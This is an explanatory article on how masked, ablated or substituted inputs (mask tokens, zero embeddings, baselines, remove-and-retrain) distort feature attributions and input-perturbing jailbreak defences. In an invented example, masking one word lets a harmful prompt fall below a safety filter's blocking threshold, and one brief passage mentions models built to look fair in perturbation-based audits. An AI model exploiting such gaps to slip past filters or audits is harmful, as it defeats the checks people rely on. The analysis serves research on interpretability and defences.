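# How masked and ablated inputs mislead safety filters and explanations of AI models

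## What does it mean to remove part of an input?

Many methods for explaining an AI model remove part of its input and measure how the output changes. If a classifier no longer detects a tumour once part of a brain scan is missing, that part presumably mattered. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. These methods usually produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relied on.

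Some defences against the misuse of language models also remove parts of the input. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks depend on their exact wording, so these defences mask, erase or scramble parts of a prompt before the model judges it or a separate safety filter scores it for harm.

Both practices treat the removed part as the only difference between the altered input and the original, although the network also responds to the gap or whatever now fills it. If the altered input is unlike anything in the network's training data, the output may change for that reason alone.

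### Where training stops constraining a network

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. A trained model therefore defines a distribution over texts (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*). It learns this distribution from its training data.

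The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs in a model's training data. An input is off-distribution if the training distribution would almost never produce it. Many models are first trained broadly and then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a narrower task. For those models, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses the fine-tuning data as the reference.

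During training, a network produces an output for each example, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The trained network returns an output for any input of the right shape, even one unlike every training example. Its output for such an input is a side effect of weights that were adjusted to fit other inputs. Two networks that agree on ordinary text can disagree on this kind of input, and their training gives no basis for calling either output wrong.

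Hase and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes BERT, an older language model, to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The random starting weights and the settings of the training run largely determine that output. If it happens to lean positive, "awful" will look far more important than "lovely", for reasons unrelated to either word.

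A network's response to unfamiliar input need not be random. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proved that a large class of common classifiers becomes arbitrarily confident far from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. They trained networks on eight datasets, only one of them text, and tested them on shifted data such as noisy photographs and sketches. As the data became less familiar, the outputs moved closer to a constant, which was usually near the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is a set of probabilities that roughly match each class's share of the training data. They attribute this to internal signals that shrink from layer to layer when the input is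 unfamiliar, until the fixed terms in the network's arithmetic dominate the result.

The proof concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, while Kang and colleagues measured more ordinary shifts, which are probably closer to masking a few words in a prompt. If the pattern they found applies, a filter trained mostly on harmless prompts would drift towards "harmless" as more words are masked, and one trained mostly on attacks would drift towards "attack". They also found exceptions, including inputs crafted to fool the network. Jailbreaks are crafted too, so the pattern may be a poor guide to how a filter handles the attacks it is meant to stop.

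Ablation means removing or overwriting part of an input, or of the network's internal activity, to see what it contributed. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way parts were removed rather than by the loss of their information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows this bias in a classifier of brain scans. The classifier correctly predicts "tumour" on a clean scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, the errors lean towards "healthy", even when the patches avoid the central area where a tumour is most likely to be. To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the model predicts each class on clean inputs and on ablated ones. If removal were neutral, these frequencies would match.

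### Every removal is a substitution

Most models require a complete input, so an experimenter can't simply leave part of it out. An image classifier, for example, requires a number for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes a patch has to choose numbers to replace it. Let $x_S$ be the parts of the input that stay and $r$ the replacement content, called the filler. The experimenter wants the output of the model $f$ on $x_S$ alone, but that output doesn't exist, so they compute $f(x_S, r)$ instead. Some attribution methods compare the real input against a reference input that they treat as carrying no information, called the baseline.

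With text, the common options are these:

- A mask token, a special vocabulary entry that some models met during training as the sign for a hidden word.
- A full stop, or some other ordinary token with little meaning of its own. The token is familiar, but its position in the middle of a clause is not.
- A zero embedding. A network first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the experimenter overwrites that list with zeros.
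- Deletion, which closes the gap and makes the text shorter.
- An attention mask. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on other positions in the text, and the mask stops it from drawing on the chosen ones. In ordinary training such masks mostly hide padding at the edge of a text and seldom leave a hole in the middle.

Experimenters also improvise replacements. In their tests on a Llama model, Sridhar and colleagues replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". A person may understand this as "unknown", but the model receives it as a run of odd letters.

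Words can be omitted from an input, so Sridhar and colleagues go too far when they list this among the things one cannot do. But the network then reads a different complete text with problems of its own, so deletion only looks like an exception to the rule. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" without its verb. The model may then respond to the bad grammar. Grammatical results can be worse. Removing "not" from "I did not steal the car" leaves an ordinary English sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change does more than remove information.

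With images, the usual fillers are black pixels, grey pixels and blur. Black and grey patches at least destroy what was underneath, but blur wipes out only fine detail and leaves large, smooth shapes, such as a mountain, recognisable. Covert and colleagues set a formal test for removal, which requires the output to be the same for any two inputs that agree on every part that stays, even if the removed parts differ. Blur fails this test because a blurred patch still depends on the original patch.

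Removing part of an input is especially difficult with decoder-only models, the type behind most chat systems, because their vocabulary has no token that stands for a missing word. They are trained to predict the next token from the tokens to its left, with no words hidden. Encoders such as BERT are trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so their training includes such a token. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, considers attribution well suited to encoders partly for this reason.

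Experimenters fall back on filling the gap with zero embeddings or with padding tokens, which exist to bring short texts up to a common length. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a decoder-only model never learned to treat either of these as an absence of information, so its output on them is extrapolation. They work for Guide Labs, whose own model does train on masked text, so they have an interest in the point, but it follows from how decoder-only training works. Filling the gap with visible characters such as underscores does not help much, because a row of underscores suggests an exam paper or a form, and the model has learned what tends to appear in those.

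### One drop, two causes

Removal is used in both audits and defences. An auditor removes words from a prompt one at a time and scores each word by how much the output changes. A defender alters the prompt before a model or filter judges it, sometimes making several altered copies and taking a vote on the results. A numerical example is the easiest way to see how far an unsuitable filler can mislead either method.

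In an invented example, a safety filter gives the prompt "How can I poison my neighbour's dog without anyone noticing?" a harm score of 0.90 out of 1. An auditor replaces "poison" with a filler, and the score falls to 0.40. The auditor might conclude that "poison" accounts for 0.50 of the score.

Now suppose the auditor puts real words into the gap, chosen because they fit the rest of the sentence, and averages the scores according to how likely each word is. To keep the arithmetic short, let there be only three candidates:

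| Word in the gap | Probability | Harm score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| catch | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| feed | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.75 |

An average over plausible words describes a filter that does not know which word was there but still reads normal English. Its score is 0.75, well above the 0.40 that the filler produced. The drop therefore splits in two:

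$$0.90 - 0.40 = (0.90 - 0.75) + (0.75 - 0.40) = 0.15 + 0.35$$

Only 0.15 of the drop comes from losing the information in the word. The other 0.35 is a reaction to the filler. The auditor who credits "poison" with the full 0.50 overstates its contribution more than threefold. If the filler had instead pushed the score up to 0.90, the word would have seemed to contribute nothing.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed averaging of this kind as a remedy for the misleading results that zeroed tokens give. Shilpika and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that writes a response. Their score for a prompt token is

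$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}$$

Here, an "unknown" token could have been any entry in the vocabulary, and the prompt keeps its length. The lower probability is a sum over all those entries, each weighted by how likely it is given the words on both sides. A decoder-only model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't output these weights directly, but Bayes' rule gives them from the model's ordinary predictions.

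The weights also cause a problem, because different people might choose different ones. In the table, "poison" has a probability of 0.50 because the phrase "without anyone noticing" already hints at something sinister. Someone who thinks first of shy animal lovers might give "feed" 0.60, "catch" 0.30 and "poison" 0.10. The average is then 0.57, and the same drop of 0.50 splits into 0.33 of lost information and 0.17 of reaction, even though the filter hasn't changed.

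Jumelet describes a standing disagreement about which kind of replacement is correct. Some researchers draw replacements that fit the remaining words, as the table does. Covert and colleagues favour this approach and argue that only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Others hold that removing a word is an intervention, which should cut the link between the word and its surroundings, so the surroundings should not determine the replacement. This is a reasonable position about causes, but in practice it means drawing words without regard to the sentence, which again produces off-distribution inputs such as "How can I Tuesday my neighbour's dog". The split between lost information and reaction depends on which replacements count as plausible, and there is no neutral way to decide that.

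Hase and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the split. The filter returned 0.40 because someone replaced the word. A filter that found the filler familiar would have had different training, so its score would describe another filter. The 0.50 is therefore a correct measurement of this filter's behaviour. Hase and colleagues think audits of this kind go wrong when people then take the number, which accidents of training have shaped, to show what the model learned about the word.

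An auditor can use that distinction to relabel the result, but it doesn't help a defence. Suppose the invented filter blocks every prompt that scores above 0.50. It blocks the original at 0.90 and would still block at the 0.75 average. But the masked copy scores 0.40 and gets through, even though the remaining text is as suspicious as before.

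## Why does the choice of filler change the explanation?

The auditor in the invented example used one filler to score the word "poison". A different filler could have produced a much higher or lower score for the same filter and prompt. Every attribution compares the real input with an altered one, so the choice of altered input affects the result. This is easiest to see in integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method whose formula includes the baseline.

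### How a black pixel loses its credit

The simplest way to score a feature is to take its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature seems to contribute nothing, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

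Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This is the score of feature $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral well enough. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the path consists of copies of the photograph that gradually brighten from black to full brightness.

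The feature scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. Changing the baseline therefore changes the difference that the scores explain.

When a feature has the same value in the input and in the baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero, so the feature's score is zero whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, including those that make up the black parts of a killer whale. This is partly intentional, because a missing feature should get no credit, but the formula treats a missing pixel and a black one the same way.

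Changing the baseline can completely reverse a result. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the input $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the first feature is the smaller one all along the path, so it gets the full credit of 1 and the second feature gets 0. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, the first feature equals its baseline value, so it gets 0 and the second feature gets 1. Both sets of scores correctly add up to 1, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

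So the choice of baseline has to rest on something outside the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, and they suggest a black image for vision models and zero embeddings for text models. They add the no-signal condition because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions could reflect the tampering.

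A zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model. One defence of using it anyway is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. That may be a good reason to treat zero as "unimportant", but the network's output at zero is still an extrapolation. Black images have a similar problem because they are usually statistical outliers for a trained model (*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, 2020).

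*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example of how a baseline of zero can mislead. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. A baseline of all zeros matches that reading, so blood sugar gets no credit for the model's alarming prediction.

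Their plots for an image classifier show another weakness. Most of the gradient accumulates early in the path, while the image is still close to the baseline, and the output barely changes after that. With a black baseline, much of each pixel's score therefore comes from the network's response to images far darker than an ordinary photograph.

### One baseline or many

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each one avoids some problem of the others and has a drawback of its own:

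| Baseline | What it contains | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The same colour everywhere | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | For each pixel, the allowed value furthest from the original | It still holds a lot of information about the original image |
| Blur | A blurred copy of the image | Smooth areas may get too little credit compared with fine detail |
| Uniform noise | A random value for each pixel | Pixels that match the noise by chance score close to zero |
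| Gaussian noise | The original image plus random noise | Chance matches again |
| Training data | Other real images | The scores need more samples to settle |

Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. Erion and colleagues turned this idea into a method called expected gradients, which draws each baseline $x'$ from a distribution $D$ and each position $\alpha$ at random from between 0 and 1:

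$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In their version, $D$ is the training data. A black pixel can now receive credit, because the same spot is not black in most other photographs. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for the images in $D$, so the comparison is at least with real images.

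Expected gradients still gives the network inputs that are rare in its training data. Halfway along a path between two photographs, the input is a blend of both, like a double exposure. The method also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). That would make sense, since nearly every background pixel differs from its counterpart in a randomly chosen photograph.

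To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels with the highest scores, and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. A better baseline should identify pixels whose removal lowers that output more. Training data and uniform noise beat most of the others. But the test also needs a filler for the removed pixels, and when they used blurred pixels, the blur baseline did equally well. Filling the gaps with blur may favour attributions that also use blur.

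They also tried removing a box around the centre of the highlighted area. All the baselines then performed about the same, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle. They did not choose a best baseline.

Choosing the baseline that produces the most convincing picture is no safer, because a picture can look right without showing what the network used. In one experiment, researchers altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner, and an explanation method called expected gradients highlighted it. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a neat outline of the digit, which most people would probably find more sensible.

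### Fillers tested against a known rule

The digit experiment worked because the researchers knew what the network relied on. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, applied the same approach to sequences of symbols. They trained small networks on artificial languages with exact rules until the networks made no errors, which is hard to achieve without following the rules. In one language, each string consists of round and square brackets, and every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right place.

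A faithful explanation should link each bracket to its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema replaced two symbols at a time, measured the change in output, and ranked all possible partners for each symbol by the size of the effect. A score of 1 means the true partner always ranked first, and random guessing scores about 0.5. They repeated the test on RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, after fine-tuning it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and compared the results with the grammatical links that an automatic parser finds between words.

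| Filler | Brackets | English |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Padding token | not tested | 0.76 |
| Random tokens, drawn one by one according to their frequency | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Tokens drawn together from real text | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Tokens that fit the remaining text | 0.96 | not tested |
| The other type of bracket | 1.00 | not applicable |

Zero was the worst filler for the brackets but one of the best for English. Tokens from real text worked very well for the brackets but no better than chance for English. The English results are less certain because nobody knows whether RoBERTa relies on the links that a parser finds. Other ways of calculating influence also produced smaller gaps between fillers. Still, a filler that recovers a known rule in one network may fail in another.

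The best filler can also depend on the attribution method. In a simpler language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are the same. Replacing pairs with symbols from correct strings revealed this rule perfectly, while using symbols from incorrect strings gave a score close to chance. A method called Archipelago did better with incorrect strings, scoring 1.00 with them and 0.24 with correct ones. It starts from a baseline string, inserts two symbols from the real input, and measures how much the output rises. If the baseline string is already correct, inserting a matching pair doesn't raise the output.

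### What a reader takes the score to mean

These comparisons test which filler gives a more accurate explanation. Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement changed the output, but they are more concerned with how people interpret the resulting score.

An explanation is "socially misaligned" if it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. The term comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who used it for models that first choose a few words and then make a prediction from them. People may think such a model based its decision on those words when it actually made the decision before choosing them.

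The unexpected information in attributions comes from accidents of training, as in the example of the lone mask token. An auditor can still trust the measured drop as a record of what one filter does with one filler, but not as evidence of what the filter learned about "poison". Retraining the filter from a different random seed could change the drop, even if the data and the filter's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed the same.

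This part of the argument holds despite the objection about causes, but the seed also influences predictions on ordinary inputs, so the misalignment is a matter of degree. Hase and colleagues also suggest what people expect without measuring it, and they note that different groups may interpret the scores differently.

### Five fillers, ten seeds

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks to find out which fillers disturb a model most, using ten random seeds for each combination. One task, SNLI, asks how two sentences relate logically, and the other, SST-2, asks whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every filler replaced the same tokens, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the filler.

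The five options were an attention mask, the mask token, deletion, zero embeddings, and an average over plausible words that BERT or RoBERTa predicted for the gap. The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT.

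Averaging over plausible words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best option, which is surprising for a method meant to keep inputs natural. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how natural the inputs are here. If "wonderful" is removed from "The film was wonderful", "terrible" fits the gap just as well, but it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. A mask token doesn't add false evidence of that kind.

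Hase and colleagues then changed the training instead of the filler. In their Counterfactual Training, each batch contains a second copy of every example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, so the model can learn from inputs that contain the filler. They tested this with BERT on SNLI, again with ten seeds per filler, but left out the average over plausible words because it required too much computation.

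After the training, accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between fillers almost disappeared. The one clear exception was a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and zero embeddings when 80% of the tokens were missing. Across six datasets, the training lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points.

The more familiar filler may not account for all of the 22.9 points, because a model that trains on fragments also gets practice at guessing from them. The retrained model is also a different model, so its explanations are useful only to someone who uses it in place of the old one. Hase and colleagues intend it to be used that way, though they can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the seed.

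### Scores that are easy to inflate

Researchers often grade an explanation by removing tokens, so the filler can distort the grade as well. Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when only the supposedly important tokens remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those tokens are removed, and higher is better.

Hase and colleagues calculated both for ordinary and retrained BERT models, using an attention mask and 500 test examples per dataset. One of their methods, random search, tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the set with the best score. Its comprehensiveness scores were lower for the retrained models on all five datasets in the main comparison:

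| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 |

Sufficiency changed little on most datasets, but on SNLI it went from −1.54 with the ordinary model to 15.38. The negative number means that the ordinary model was slightly more confident with a few selected tokens than with the full text. Hase and colleagues explain that sets of tokens that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. A search for the best explanation can therefore select the tokens that the model reacts to most oddly.

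Comprehensiveness may have fallen partly because the retrained models handle gaps better. Either way, a higher score for the ordinary model does not make its explanations better, and Hase and colleagues warn against preferring such a model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain.

Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The only method that consistently beat random search starts from several random sets of tokens, swaps tokens in and out, and keeps each swap that improves the score. Because both searches optimize the score directly, their results are only as reliable as the model's response to the filler.

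A developer could also exploit this weakness. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model to look fair in audits that alter its inputs.

### Is a mask token safe in current language models?

BERT's first round of training included its mask token, but chat models usually aren't trained with one. Two recent papers treat this problem very differently.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unfamiliar altered film reviews were to Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. They first recorded how improbable the model found 200 original reviews, and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. They then replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted an altered review as off-distribution if it passed the threshold. For the instruction-tuned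 version, which its developers trained to follow requests in general, the shares were:

| Filler | Tokens chosen by gradient size | Tokens chosen by erasure | Tokens chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Attention mask | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

When another language model rewrote the gaps, the shares were between 1.3% and 10.9%.

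By contrast, with a second version of Gemma, fine-tuned on the film reviews, no filler took more than 2.3% of reviews past the threshold. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to altered text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such changes. The percentages may therefore be low partly because the fine-tuned model no longer detects strange text.

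The test measures how improbable the text is to the model, not how far the filler shifts the model's answer. A second result suggests that the filler also affects explanations. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked attribution methods by how many tokens they had to replace before the model changed its answer. The rankings were similar across fillers for the fine-tuned model, but for the instruction-tuned model they agreed well only when a language model rewrote the gaps.

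Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, take the opposite view of mask tokens. They studied how small changes in formatting, such as "ANSWER" for "Answer", affect 50 open models. For each prompt they calculated interactions, which are effects that a group of words has only when all of its words are present. In their example, "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word means alone. For two words, the interaction is

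$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the model's score for the correct answer with only the named words of the pair left visible. Three of the four terms come from masked inputs, so the filler has a large part in the result.

Qin and colleagues justify their choice of method by writing that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". Their experiments measure how much the interactions change between formats, not whether masking introduces such artifacts. They also prove that the interactions add up to the model's output on every masked input, but this follows from algebra and would hold however strange those outputs were.

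Their "mask token" also varies between models. They use each model's unknown-word token if it has a suitable one, and otherwise a padding token. In many of the Qwen models the padding token also marks the end of a text, and in Qwen3-8B it is one that pads images. Differences between models may therefore partly reflect different fillers. Comparing two formats in the same model is safer because the filler is the same, although its effect may not cancel out.

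The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since Qin and colleagues tested no Gemma models. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did test the claim on one model, and the unknown-word token, which Qin and colleagues prefer, did worst. Without a similar test on the other models, there is little reason to assume that a mask token is neutral in a model that was never trained with one.

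## Can retraining tell lost information from an unfamiliar input?

To make the filler familiar, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, put it into the training data and trained new models from scratch. If a new model still does badly on inputs with gaps, the strangeness of the gaps can't be the reason. They called the method remove and retrain (ROAR) and used it to grade attribution methods for image classifiers:

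1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores, and replace the top 10% with a flat average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Do the same for the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five training runs each time, and again for pixels chosen at random.

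Removing the pixels that a good attribution method finds should lower the new classifier's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Lower accuracy therefore means a better score for the method.

### What 90% of the pixels are worth

The case for retraining rests mostly on one result. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, scored 76.68% on the complete photographs but only 0.5% on the altered ones. After training on altered photographs, it reached 63.53%. The drop splits in the same way as the drop for "poison":

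$$76.68 - 0.50 = (76.68 - 63.53) + (63.53 - 0.50) = 13.15 + 63.03$$

On this reading, lost information accounts for about 13 points and the networks' reaction to the filler for about 63. The split is approximate because retraining also gave the networks practice at guessing from fragments.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features carried the answer. Each example has 16 features:

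$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only four of the 16 features contain $z$, because the other twelve entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are zero. The noise $\eta$ affects every feature, with strengths set by $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise. The features were removed in an order meant to be the worst possible, starting with the twelve that don't contain $z$. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve were gone.

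They count this as a success for ROAR, but the algebra allows another reading. The best-fitting linear model does use the twelve features, to measure the shared noise and subtract it from the four features that contain $z$. The quick drop therefore correctly reflected the original model's reliance on all 16. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four features alone, so it performs almost as well without the others. In this example, ROAR therefore describes the data rather than the original model.

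### Worse than random

Several well-known attribution methods did badly. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed:

| How the removed pixels were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% |

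Guided backprop computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backprop also did worse than random choice on photographs of birds and of food, except that guided backprop did slightly better than random when just 10% of the pixels were missing. With 90% missing, all three also did worse than the edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

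It would be surprising if an attribution method that uses the network's own weights did worse than chance at identifying what the network relies on. High accuracy after retraining can have other causes, some unrelated to the quality of the attribution.

### A stand-in for the model

Retraining tests a different network from the one that produced the attributions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the original network very likely used the removed pixels too. That is plausible for networks of the same design trained on the same photographs, but their artificial data shows that a model and its retrained replacement can rely on different features.

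*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) measured how much retraining changes a network. It compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, with versions retrained on images missing half of their patches. The missing patches were blacked out for the ResNet and left out of the input for the transformer. As more patches disappeared, the original and retrained ResNets behaved quite differently, but the two transformers behaved much the same. So the transformer hardly needed retraining, while the ResNet needed it and became a noticeably different network as a result.

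ROAR also takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rates ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but notes that the computation required has limited it to small-scale use.

ROAR trains a separate set of networks for every attribution method and discards them after the test, whereas Counterfactual Training produces a model that is meant to be used.

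### When a second clue survives

Inputs often contain the same information twice, so removing one copy has no visible effect. Suppose a dataset consists of two reviews in equal numbers, "Great film, loved it" and "Awful film, hated it", and a classifier uses only the first word. A faithful attribution would credit only that word.

If ROAR masks one word per review, it masks "great" or "awful". The retrained model then learns to use "loved" and "hated" instead, and its accuracy stays at 100%. Masking one random word also leaves at least one of these clues, so the faithful attribution scores no better than a random one.

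When two words are masked, ROAR removes the first word and, since the other three are tied, one of those at random. In a third of the reviews, this removes both clues and the model has to guess, so accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 50 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 \approx 83\%$. Random masking removes both clues in only one review out of six, which gives an accuracy of about 92%.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address this with Recursive ROAR, which computes new attributions after each round of masking and retraining. In the example, the model from the first round relies on "loved" and "hated", so the second round masks those:

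| Words masked | Random | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 50% |

They applied it to eight text datasets, masking another 10% of the tokens in each round. Their score is 0 if an attribution method does no better than random masking, and 100 if its first round of masking does as much damage as masking everything. Some of the results for RoBERTa were:

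| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence logic) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes (patient records) | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial reading questions) | 34.0 | −27.9 |

The scores for the last two datasets varied widely between training runs. Even so, neither method was better throughout. Unlike in the image experiments, the gradient usually beat random masking. On the patient records, which are long and repetitive, it did so only with the recursive version, so redundancy had hidden a useful attribution.

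This fix worsens the problem of testing a retrained network in place of the original, because each round explains the network from the round before. Madsen and colleagues accept that their scores apply to a type of model, not to any single trained copy.

### The gaps give the answer away

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR covers it with grey. A network retrained on these pictures can still classify them by the position of the grey area. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution method gets a bad score even though it highlighted the right pixels.

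This example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already proved a more extreme version for systems that learn to select features and predict from them at the same time. Such a system can encode the class by selecting a single feature, for instance the third pixel for the third class, regardless of that pixel's value.

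Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is all the retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. A filler of a single colour shows where the mask is, so the third term is close to zero and almost nothing offsets the information leaked by the mask's shape.

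Researchers measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone, without any of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% with the complete photographs.

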